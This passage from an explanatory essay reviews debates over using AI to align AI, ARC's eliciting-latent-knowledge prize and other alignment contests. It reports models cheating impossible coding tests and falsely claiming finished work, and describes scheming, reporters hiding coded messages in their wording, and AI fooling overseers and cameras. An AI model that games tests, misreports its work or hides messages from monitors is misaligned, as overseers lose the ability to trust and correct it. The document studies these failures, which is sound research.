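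Many readers thought this ignored how engineers work. One worked for a company that builds reliable data storage out of unreliable parts, using spare copies and checks that detect when data has changed. Wentworth answered that engineers have a very good theory of such errors, and that nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Another commenter added that machine parts fail at random and mostly independently, whereas a misaligned AI might steer towards a failure that the safeguards don't cover. Preventing that is closer to computer security than to ordinary safety engineering.

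The storage engineer suggested that the overseer should only be able to switch the stronger AI off. If such an overseer fails, people are no worse off than they would be without it, unless it has made them careless. Suppose an overseer catches half of all dangerous behaviour, but its developers feel safe enough to run three times as many risky experiments. The dangerous behaviour it misses will then be one and a half times the total they would have faced without it.

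Another commenter proposed a chain that starts with an ordinary Tokyo policeman, in which each member trains a slightly stronger successor that still does what the previous one wants. Wentworth imagined a hundred creatures between the policeman and Godzilla, and thought the length of the chain guaranteed that something would go wrong. If each of 100 links independently holds 99 per cent of the time, all of them hold only about 37 per cent of the time. The commenter had in mind many interlinked chains, so that people could survive one broken link, which helps if the links fail for different reasons.

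Wentworth also narrowed his claim during the argument. He was mainly objecting to plans that rely mostly on one AI to save people from another. He thought AI research assistants had other problems but largely avoided this one, because a person stays involved.

### Questions that nobody asks

Suppose an AI designs a factory, and the AI's overseers ask whether the factory will pollute the river. The AI correctly answers that it won't. Nobody asks about the groundwater, which the factory will poison. The AI hasn't lied or hidden anything, so a search for deception would find none. *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes this kind of failure.

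A commenter called Buck suggested that the overseers ask the AI broader questions, such as whether people would be happy with the results of the plan, and repeat them every five minutes. Buck thought an AI would be able to answer correctly well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone as a side effect, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate, and the AI would be thinking about deceiving people after all.

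Wentworth replied that nobody knew how to train an AI to look up the answer in its own knowledge and report it. GPT-3, a language model of the time, would produce whatever text usually followed such a question on the internet. An engineer might inspect the model, find no deception and tell the boss, who would trust an answer that had nothing to do with the plan. Wentworth expected the general failure to persist under new training methods. Today's chatbots answer questions much better than GPT-3 did, but the failure could persist because training a model to give answers that people rate highly doesn't guarantee that its answers reflect its knowledge.

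William_S proposed rewarding an AI for writing a critique that makes people unhappy with a plan. Such an AI would have a reason to look for the groundwater problem without being asked. He saw that it might also talk people out of good plans, so the proposal would need a further step, such as a debate between two AIs. He called this a "hard but potentially tractable problem".

Rohin Shah, another researcher, doubted that an AI could do much harm without thinking about its overseers. He argued that while it runs on computers that people can switch off, it has to consider what they will notice and reject the easiest plans, such as asking for more resources, because those would reveal what it is up to. Wentworth thought his objection applied even to an AI slightly more capable than humans, since people already overlook what matters when they deal with someone much cleverer. They did not settle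 the question, and the answer may depend on how closely people watch the AI.

### Splitting the work into small pieces

Some schemes avoid relying on one very clever AI by splitting a hard question into easier ones. Each easier question goes to an AI that imitates a human, which can split it again and pass the parts to copies of itself. People then need to trust only the imitation of a human, and the tree of copies can tackle problems no single human could.

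Wentworth accepts that people can split some problems well, as they do in production lines and in markets with many interchangeable products. But he argues that alignment contains a great many sub-problems, and that a single one that nobody can split would spoil the result.

He also worries that an answer could travel up the tree because it is compelling, whether or not it is true. A copy far down the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the message is compelling enough, the copies at each level pass it on. If every copy splits its question into ten and the tree is five levels deep, the bottom level produces 100,000 answers. If one in 10,000 of those is false but irresistible, about ten such messages start up the tree.

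Wei Dai replied that Wentworth was relying too much on the failings of human organisations. Economists usually trace those failings to people having different interests, whereas copies of one person would want the same things. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Wei Dai was also sceptical of the scheme, but he didn't think Wentworth had explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

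### Clients who can't judge the expert

Wentworth's 2023 post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven mutually perpendicular red lines, some drawn in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see why this is impossible. Wentworth argues that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the same position. They couldn't tell a solution from confident nonsense, and because they wouldn't notice a failure, they couldn't improve by trial and error.

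He recommends that the client learn more about alignment, because even partial knowledge makes a person more likely to notice that something is wrong. He gives similar advice to people who want to build AI tools for researchers, because he thinks most of them don't know what slows research down. Coding an experiment takes him hours or days, but deciding which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. If the decision takes 30 days and the coding takes two, a tool that makes coding instant shortens the project by only about 6 per cent.

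Wentworth still thought good AI tools could plausibly double the speed of research on the hardest problems, and perhaps multiply it by five or ten. A researcher called Eli reminded him in *Utilizing AI for alignment* that alignment researchers already used a language model every time they searched Google.

A later reviewer of the outsourcing post thought it had missed its opponents' main reason for hope, which is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were generally false, the reviewer argued, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. Another commenter pointed out that the post's objection applies to human researchers too, because people who are too ignorant to recognise good alignment research can't rely on humans to do it either.

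Wentworth answered that people who want to outsource alignment are usually trying to avoid its hard problems, so they know less than those who work on them. One researcher said this didn't describe him. He thought people should work on alignment now partly to get better at automating it later. He also thought that if today's researchers could succeed with much more time, they could probably succeed with many AIs of roughly human ability.

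### How many convincing proposals are wrong?

The most mathematical version of this dispute took place in 2022, in the comments on a post by Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI. Leike argued that people could aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI just good and trustworthy enough to help them develop better alignment techniques, without having to solve alignment once and for all.

One commenter considered all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible documents that are 10,000 bits long, a page or less of text. He supposed that 2²⁰⁰ of them would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of these would work. If someone picks a promising-looking proposal at random, the chance that it works is 2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 2²⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

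More careful review helps less than one might hope. A commenter guessed that a persuasive document would fool Paul Christiano less often the longer he studied it, but that 2¹⁵⁰ documents would still persuade him after five years. If so, the chance that a persuasive proposal works is only 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a million billion.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that proposals are picked at random. Nobody writes proposals that way, as the commenter who did the calculation acknowledged. He expected honest human researchers to explore only a tiny part of the 2²⁰⁰ possibilities, and most of that part to be correct. He concluded that an AI's proposals need some similar tendency towards the truth, because selecting them for looking good can't provide it.

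One critic pointed out that the argument applies equally to human authors, who do produce good work. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short. But he thought that when the review is long and informed critics point out holes, doing good work rapidly becomes the easier way to pass, depending on the type of work.

The two sides assume different things about where proposals come from and who checks them. The effect is easier to see with less extreme numbers. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposals are sound, and reviewers always accept 90 of those 100.

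| Who writes and who checks | Unsound proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| People trying to be right, ordinary reviewer | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| An AI trained to impress the reviewer | 810 of 900 | 10% |
| The same AI, reviewer helped by informed critics | 9 of 900 | 91% |

In the second row, review achieves nothing, since 10 per cent of the proposals were already sound before anyone read them. Wentworth assumes something like this row in his objections, while the optimists expect the third. The thread contains no evidence about which is closer to the truth.

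Another commenter suggested training an AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for impressing reviewers, so that its errors would be no better disguised than human ones. A sceptic thought people are too easily persuaded by informal arguments even when nobody is trying to fool them. He gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard, guessing that designing it took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning how to recognise a good cipher. Even then, nobody had proved it secure.

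Leike himself doubted the strongest version of the claim, that unaided people could reliably reject every bad proposal, though he wasn't certain they would fail with the first useful systems. Wrongly rejecting good proposals would matter much less, because an AI could keep producing more. He hoped reviewers with AI assistance could catch the bad ones.

### What laboratories do now

OpenAI adopted a plan of this type in July 2023. According to the AXRP podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a new team would try to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. OpenAI promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. The forum post *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* welcomed the money, but its author was "deeply, deeply skeptical" and couldn't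 see how the plan made the hard parts easier. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

After the team ended, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) still called the idea a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped to invent AI debate as a method of oversight. The plan they examine is close to the chain of policemen. People and copies of one AI study its slightly more capable successor and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. If that probability is low enough, the successor joins the workforce that assesses the next model.

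AI agents already do some alignment work. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, which Bowkis and colleagues cite as an example of AI generating tests for other AI. Agents also monitor models for misbehaviour and try out training methods to raise a score that human researchers have chosen.

One such score is "performance gap recovered", which measures how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model would get 90 per cent if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 80 per cent by training on the supervisor's flawed answers, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points, or two-thirds of the gap. An agent can test many methods against this score without human help. People still have to judge whether a method that raises the score would also work on an AI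 more capable than they are.

Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people tend to get wrong in consistent ways. An AI that learns from human ratings of this work will learn to make the mistakes that humans don't notice. It may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

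Current models already misreport their work when it is difficult. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29 per cent of the time. Both models date from earlier in 2026. These deceptions are fairly easy to catch because the testers know the tasks are impossible, but an unsound argument about a future AI's motives would be much harder to recognise.

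Even correct research can mislead people who treat related results as independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. If each result is twice as likely when the AI is honest, and people start at even odds, ten independent papers raise the odds of honesty to 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1 and cut the chance of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rest on one unproven theory of how models behave, they may be worth little more than a single paper, which would leave the odds near 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming near 33 per cent. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share a mistake.

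In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these, but alignment researchers may not get several tries. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, takes some comfort in the fact that AI work is hard to evaluate in many fields, including research that makes AI more capable. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve the problem, and until they do, the difficulty may also slow dangerous progress. But he warns that the solutions may come too late for alignment, where the stakes may also be higher.

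Some critics reject the whole approach. *Against Muddling Through* objects to plans that rely on AIs to do most of the alignment work, and predicts that the current path of AI research will kill everyone. In a related exchange, one researcher argued that aligning an AI just capable enough to take over the research might be much easier than aligning a vastly superhuman one directly. The reply was that nobody can engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or strong, which would make even the first AI in the chain untrustworthy.

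### A flaw or a condition?

Forum critics recognized that using one AI to align another requires someone who can tell sound alignment work from work that only looks sound, before people rely on it. They didn't show that this is impossible. A newcomer who proposes an AI helper without explaining how anyone would check its work has left out the hardest part. Wentworth was right to reject such a proposal as a solution, though Hubinger was right that it could still be a good subject for research.

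The condition is much easier to meet for some tasks than for others. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run a piece of code. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an experiment on a weak model reveals anything about a strong one. Splitting the judgement into smaller ones, as the tree of copies would, may help if each is easier to get right. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this holds in alignment research, and say existing methods don't cover how to recombine answers that share the same uncertainties.

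They also propose two experiments that could replace some of the guesses in the 2022 thread. In one, a team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. In the other, non-experts would judge work in a field where experts already know the right answer. The researchers could then measure how many unsound papers get through and how much AI critics reduce that number.

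## What did a prize contest for alignment proposals reveal?

Forum critics choose which proposals to answer, and nobody counts the ones they skip. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation, tried a more systematic approach. It offered money for ideas on one narrow problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 proposals received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000.

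Latent knowledge is information that an AI has worked out but that doesn't appear in its output. If people could reliably extract it, they could ask an AI whether its plan had a hidden problem and believe the answer, instead of judging the plan by how good it looks.

### A diamond, a camera and two kinds of reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of traps and sensors. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, uses the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI considers many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

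Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that ends with a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens would look perfect. But the predictor has to account for the photograph to predict the video correctly, so the AI already contains the information that something is wrong.

To extract this information, the designers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in English. They train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly when people aren't sure. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

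| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply correct answers for the top two rows, where both reporters get full marks. The reporters disagree only when the picture is fake, and in that case people don't know the right answer. The warehouse robot that might have learned to look for red labels presents the same difficulty.

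Training may even favour the human simulator. If fake pictures fool the human graders in 5 of 1,000 training cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes and agrees with the graders in all 1,000 cases, while the direct translator agrees with them in only 995.

Christiano and his co-authors recommend the obvious remedy, installing more cameras. But they don't want to depend on it, because an AI that searches for plans that look good may also find ways to fool the new cameras.

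### What counted as breaking a proposal

ARC works on such problems by playing a game called builder and breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a case in which it would produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the case is inconsistent or that the method would work anyway. If neither argument holds, the builder has to propose a different method.

In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, then supplies the training answers. The camera might have 100 software flaws, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training should favour the direct translator.

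The breaker answers with a more diligent human simulator, which checks for all 100 flaws and so gets every training case right. But it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands, and a powerful AI might find such an attack.

In a valid counterexample, the AI understands the question and gives an answer that is plainly wrong and that it knows is wrong. The case doesn't have to be likely. The Alignment Research Center told entrants in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that these failures "may or may not come up in practice". One counterexample therefore rules out a method, whether the method would fail with one AI design in a thousand or with 999.

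A proposal could also fail by requiring too much computing power. ARC wanted methods that need only slightly more than training the same AI without them, since developers might otherwise choose the cheaper, unsafe version. An honest reporter that made training take ten times as much computing power would not have counted as a solution.

Christiano and colleagues had two reasons for such a strict standard. They feared that a method that works on AI of human ability could stop working soon afterwards, before anyone had time to replace it. They also thought testing ideas on simple imaginary cases would be faster than waiting for experiments. The standard makes sense if the aim is a method that always works, but it gives no estimate of how often a rejected method would work.

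Entrants didn't have to solve ELK to win a prize. ARC had published a list of nine features that could make the problem hard, such as a predictor that describes the world in concepts very different from human ones. A proposal earned $5,000 if it could handle all nine and forced the judges to think of something new. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an unfamiliar idea that was especially promising or that took a new idea to break, but the largest prize it awarded was $20,000. The judges also had counterexamples to the winning families of proposals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) has since presented an impossibility result that holds even with perfect feedback during training.

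### Rewarding varied answers

Some entrants noticed that a direct translator's answers vary more than a human simulator's. If two videos look the same but the diamond is missing in one case, a human simulator asked whether the diamond is there answers "yes" both times, while a direct translator answers "no" in the case where it is missing. These entrants proposed giving extra reward to reporters whose answers vary in this way.

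A reporter can earn this reward by guessing. Suppose that in 100 identical videos a thief leaves by one of four doors that the camera can't see, using each door 25 times. A direct translator names each door 25 times and is always right. Another reporter picks a door at random, using the predictor's internal numbers as the source of randomness. It also names each door about 25 times, but it is right in only about 25 of the 100 cases. The two sets of answers are equally varied, so the reward doesn't favour the direct translator.

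ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries received honourable mentions. The repair was to reward useful variety in the reporter's answers. A second AI uses the answers for a task, most often guessing the predictor's internal numbers, and the reporter gets more reward when the second AI does well. Random answers shouldn't help much if the second AI has limited computing power, because it would have to work out how the reporter had picked them.

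The judges replied that the reporter could hide messages in its wording. For example, it could say "The diamond is safe", "The diamond's safe", "It is safe" or "It's safe". Each choice among these four versions conveys two bits, so 50 answers could carry 100 bits about the predictor. The second AI would do its task well and the reporter would earn its reward, but the answers could still be what a fooled human would say.

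Many entrants anticipated that the reporter could hide messages in its answers, so they restricted it to a few short answers, such as "yes" and "no", and penalised it for contradicting itself. The judges then needed a harder counterexample, in which the reporter still sends a message by choosing among stories that all fit the video. People watching a vault can't tell what is happening on the far side of the moon, so the reporter could encode a message in its answers to questions about that. Entrants could exclude irrelevant questions, but the video also leaves some relevant ones open, such as whether somebody has tampered with the camera. The reporter might therefore use the answer people most need as part of its code.

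Honest answers may carry less information than a code. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability *p* carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, or about 0.47 bits if the true answer is "yes" 90 per cent of the time. A hundred independent honest answers then carry about 47 bits, while a reporter that ignores the truth can encode 100 bits in its answers to the same questions.

ARC gave prizes to entries that survived until this last step. The judges weren't sure that a reporter could build such a code with a reasonable amount of computation. They had to assume it could, which they considered a substantial extra assumption about the world.

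### Requiring answers to change smoothly

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the contest's first round, proposed using the fact that small changes in the world usually change the true answer only a little. A thief might put up a screen showing a film of the diamond, then steal the diamond behind it. If the screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt as on the one before, the camera catches it going up on the first nine attempts but misses the tenth, which happens between two frames.

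The vault is almost unchanged between the ninth attempt and the tenth, and a direct translator reports that the diamond is gone both times. A human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe" because the tenth attempt is the first that would fool a person watching. The designers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

This works only if similar internal states represent similar situations. The predictor might store its model of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them barely changes the list, but it can change what the list describes from a safe diamond to a stolen one. The direct translator's answer should then change sharply, and the penalty would apply even though the new answer is correct.

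A designer could try to fix the scheme by training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly. The judges doubted that a suitable representation always exists, because small causes sometimes have large effects. For example, a ball rolling towards the top of a hill rolls back if it is slightly too slow and goes over if it is slightly faster, so a tiny difference in speed leads to a large difference in position a few seconds later. The judges said that someone might still find a definition of smoothness that favours the direct translator, but that they had not seen one.

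### Training a sequence of reporters

Three of the winning entries started with a simple predictor, for which honest reporting may be the easiest thing to learn. The designers would then train a slightly better predictor, adapt the old reporter to it, and repeat until they reached the powerful predictor they wanted. This plan resembles the chain of policemen that a commenter proposed in reply to Wentworth, in that each reporter inherits its honesty from the one before.

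This might work if training selects the simpler change to the reporter at each step. For example, if adapting an honest reporter to the next predictor has a complexity of 10, and replacing it with a human simulator has a complexity of 50, the reporter stays honest at every step. After ten steps the honest changes add up to 100, but that total doesn't affect which change training selects. The judges noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that an AI trained to be honest early will stay honest because dishonesty would require a bigger change.

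The counterexample is a predictor that starts to calculate its predictions in a new way. In the Game of Life, a predictor can track every cell on the grid, or it can track "gliders", small patterns that move across it. A predictor that has always tracked cells might begin to give a little weight to a second calculation based on gliders. The reporter then has to translate gliders as well, even though they hardly affect the predictions yet. If the penalty for learning to translate them is 80, the penalty for adding a human simulator for that part is lower. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's calculations honestly and imitate people for the rest.

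A builder might hope that the predictor will learn to convert gliders into cells to help it make predictions, since the reporter could then reuse the conversion. The judges answered that the predictor might improve its predictions more by using the same computation to refine the glider calculation, until it no longer needed to track cells.

### More than half the listed winners had the same idea

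ARC listed 29 successful entries by family. Two were by Holden Karnofsky, who could not receive money because he was on ARC's board.

| What the proposal does | Successful entries listed |
|---|---|
| Rewards a reporter for being useful to another AI | 16 |
| Penalises a reporter for using too many parts of the predictor | 6 |
| Trains a sequence of reporters | 3 |
| Compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 |
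| Requires the reporter's answers to change smoothly | 1 |
| Tests a reporter by changing the predictor's state | 1 |

Of the 29, 16 (55 per cent) shared one central idea. The families that ARC described, including those that won nothing, covered about 90 per cent of all submissions. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

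At least on this problem, people who knew the field well produced proposals that failed in the same ways as everyone else's. Carl Shulman and Karnofsky are among the 16, and both had discussed the original report with its authors. A player of *The Friendly AI Game* had credited Shulman in 2011 with the objection about nuclear war. Abram Demski had earlier shared a first prize in another alignment contest. Marks and Demski were each the only listed winner in their family of proposals, but the judges had counterexamples to their ideas too.

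The convergence is weaker evidence about how people think than the 55 per cent figure suggests. Every entrant was supposed to start from the same report. ARC also told them in the rules that better training data probably wouldn't be enough, and that the most likely surprise would be a way to make cheating computationally difficult, probably with the AI's own help. Rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI fits this hint well. The 29 are also all winners, so an idea could be common among them because it suited ARC's rules.

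Some entries that won no prize relied on ideas familiar from the forums, such as adding sensors, having AI assistants help the human graders, and training several reporters and trusting the ones that agree. Agreement doesn't help if most of the reporters have learned to make the same mistake. If 95 are human simulators and 5 are direct translators, a majority vote will always give the human simulators' answer.

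Another group proposed rewarding the reporter for helping a person predict the rest of the video. The flaw in this proposal is less obvious. If the camera will keep showing a fake diamond, a person who believes the diamond is safe will predict the video perfectly, so the false answer is more useful for this task than the true one.

### What the judges thought of their own judging

ARC warned that not winning a prize "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal", since many interesting ideas failed to meet the formal condition. It said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes. It didn't plan to correct them because it didn't have time.

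The rules were one source of inconsistency. When several people submitted similar ideas, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could publish a counterexample that all later entries had to address, so an idea that won money in January might have won nothing in February. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had the same effect before the contest began. It gave counterexamples to suggestions by four people, three of whom ARC later paid between $2,000 and $5,000. Anyone who had the same ideas a month later would have found the counterexamples already published.

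The payments fit this pattern. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges awarded $70,000 for the first 30 proposals, about $2,300 each. That leaves about $204,000 for the other 167, or about $1,200 each. The longer list of counterexamples could explain the difference, but so could changing standards or weaker entries.

The judges did not always believe their counterexamples were realistic. Two winning entries proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what a human observer would believe. ARC replied that the compression program could itself imitate a human and store only what the human would conclude. But ARC added that this might take an impractical amount of computation, and that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". A developer who wanted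 to make deception less likely might reasonably use such a method, even though ARC had found a counterexample to it.

### A prize for the best work

The AI Alignment Prize, which Christiano funded in 2017 and 2018, accepted any publicly posted idea about alignment from anyone, whether technical, philosophical or strategic. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported more than 40 entries in the first round and tripled the planned prize money to $15,000. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, is the reader who in 2011 proposed an AI confined to the Game of Life.

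| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Money for main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 (participants) | 2 | $10,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| ELK contest | 197 | 32 | $250,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | $61,000 |

The judges could reward part of a proposal. In the first round they gave John Maxwell $2,000 because they found his philosophical ideas intriguing, although they said they "aren't fans" of his overall scheme. Those ideas might have been lost in a forum thread that ended when someone showed the scheme wouldn't work.

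Most of the money went to people who already worked in the field. The organisers listed an institutional affiliation for the winners of eight of the 11 prizes in the first two rounds. After Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported the second round's results in April, a commenter asked why the $5,000 first prize had gone to a 67-page paper that was already under way. One reply was that if such work were excluded, winners would feel obliged to claim that the prize had prompted theirs, and nobody could check.

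When participation fell in the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) more than doubled the time allowed. They received only ten entries in the fourth round and closed the prize. One reader suggested that about 30 people had tried once and then given up because the winning entries looked so polished. The reader had felt the same way in the second round. Others blamed the modest prizes or the fading novelty.

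The contest produced some work that might not otherwise exist. Scott Garrabrant said that his winning post on what goes wrong when people optimise an imperfect measure had sat in his drafts for months, about 20 per cent written. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round, thought she probably wouldn't have written her essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. This evidence is self-reported, and both winners already worked in the field. Slepnev concluded from the discussion that a prize for the best work was a poor way to attract newcomers, writing in the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* that "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes". Another commenter offered to write up the lessons of the prize within a month, but readers were still asking for them later.

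### A contest aimed at newcomers

AI Alignment Awards, announced in November 2022, mainly targeted newcomers. It accepted entries of up to 500 words on two problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The second was how to build an AI that lets people shut it down. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $75,000 to support the contest on the shutdown problem.

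The organisers asked entrants who proposed a solution to the shutdown problem to describe how it might fail, which made them partly their own critics. A commenter quoted an early version of the rules that gave 25 per cent of the marks for explaining a proposal's limitations, 25 per cent for understanding the problem and 50 per cent for explaining how the idea would help. The organisers then replaced that version, so the judges may not have used it.

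An entry could therefore win without surviving a counterexample. AI Alignment Awards gave Thane Ruthenis, who had also succeeded in the ELK contest, $11,000 for an account of how an AI comes to adopt the wrong goal. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that the proposal wasn't particularly promising, "as the author recognizes", but he praised Ruthenis's unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem.

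Two of the seven winners proved theorems about shutdown, which is an unusual result for a contest aimed at newcomers. Maximilian Snyder showed that two reasonable-sounding requirements conflict:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI should prefer the one with the higher average score.
- If one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI should prefer it, whatever it does to the chance of shutdown.

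The table gives an example with four actions.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The AI prefers A to B because they have the same chance of shutdown and A has the higher average score. It prefers B to C because B scores higher whether or not shutdown happens. By the same two rules, it prefers C to D and D to A. Its preferences are circular, so whichever action it picks, it would rather take another.

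The theorem means that any proposed solution to the shutdown problem must give up at least one of the two requirements, but it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. Nate Soares, another judge, expected the theorem to be useful for analysing proposals, since a critic can ask which requirement the author has dropped and why. It applies to any scheme that accepts both requirements, whereas an ordinary counterexample breaks only one scheme.

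Some readers objected to the judges. One estimated from a quick look at their publications that the four judges had only one first-author paper between them at the leading machine-learning conferences. Another, who had worked on the shutdown problem, associated two of the judges with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. He considered the technical side of the shutdown problem mostly solved and listed papers with mathematical proofs. The organisers answered that they had chosen people who had thought hard about the contest's two problems, including first authors of key papers on each. Their report describes only the seven winning entries, so readers can't tell whether the judges were unfair to the rest.

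### What a contest adds to a comment thread

One criticism can apply to many proposals when they all address the same problem. In *The Friendly AI Game*, each proposal had a different goal and different assumptions about what the AI could do, so critics had to start again with every entry. The ELK entrants all faced the same vault and the same nine difficulties, so the judges could answer 16 successful entries with one argument about hidden messages, and later entrants knew exactly what they had to overcome.

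The organisers also had a duty to answer. ARC invited even dumb questions and promised to do its best to answer all of them in the comments. It also offered to tell people who emailed an outline whether it might qualify, but warned that it could run out of time. In the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, the organisers emailed feedback to entrants, and Slepnev later published a summary of what he typically told them. Nobody makes that promise in an ordinary forum thread, and at least one objection in *The Friendly AI Game* never got a reply.

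A contest is useful mainly because the number of entries is known. Wentworth could only guess how many newcomers begin with the same kind of idea, but ARC could report that a few families of ideas covered about 90 per cent of 197 proposals. These proposals came from people who chose to work on ELK, often after reading a long technical report. The figure therefore doesn't show which errors are common among people who choose their own problem, who made most of the errors in the critics' lists.

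Outsiders also can't check most of the judging. ARC decided not to publish all the submissions, though it encouraged entrants to post their own. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize decided against promising to publish all their entries, because they wanted to draw attention to the winners. In a forum thread, a reader can still find a good idea years after everyone ignored it. In the ELK contest, such an idea is most likely to be among the roughly 20 proposals that fit none of ARC's families, but ARC's report doesn't describe them.

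## How do forums decide which proposals are read?

Unlike contest judges, who read every entry, forum readers choose which posts to open. Before 2023, LessWrong left most of the filtering to its readers. A moderator looked at each newcomer's first post and usually published it if it was earnest and fairly well written, even if the moderator thought it was bad. Moderators would often "approve and downvote" a post, which meant publishing it and casting an early vote against it.

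Having many people judge a proposal protects a good idea from one moderator's mistake, but it uses up readers' time. One moderator pointed out that a post reaches a score of −20 only after several people have looked at it and voted it down. Even then, it can turn up in search results and in the list of all posts.

In April 2023, as many newcomers interested in AI were arriving, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. It compared LessWrong to a university, which has room for people who are still learning but doesn't admit everyone. Posts about AI faced a higher standard because there were so many of them. Raemon advised people whose AI posts fell short to read for about 16 hours, think about one unanswered question for another four, and then write up the result. He was happy to lose people who seemed confused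 and weren't willing to do 20 hours of work.

Moderators soon began rejecting first posts and comments outright. One moderator estimated that they rejected about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users met their standard. On those figures, they turned down at least three-quarters of newcomers' comments. They also rejected a few posts a day.

*[New] Rejected Content Section* then introduced a public log of everything the moderators had rejected, usually with an explanation. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can message the moderators, raise it in a monthly discussion thread or write a post about it. The announcement gave these standard reasons for rejection:

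- The post is about AI and is poor or too introductory.
- It ignores earlier discussion that most readers already know.
- It lacks basic habits of reasoning that the site expects, such as defining terms and stating uncertainty.
- Its opening doesn't make the main point clear.
- Its reasoning is muddled, for example because the conclusions don't follow from the premises.
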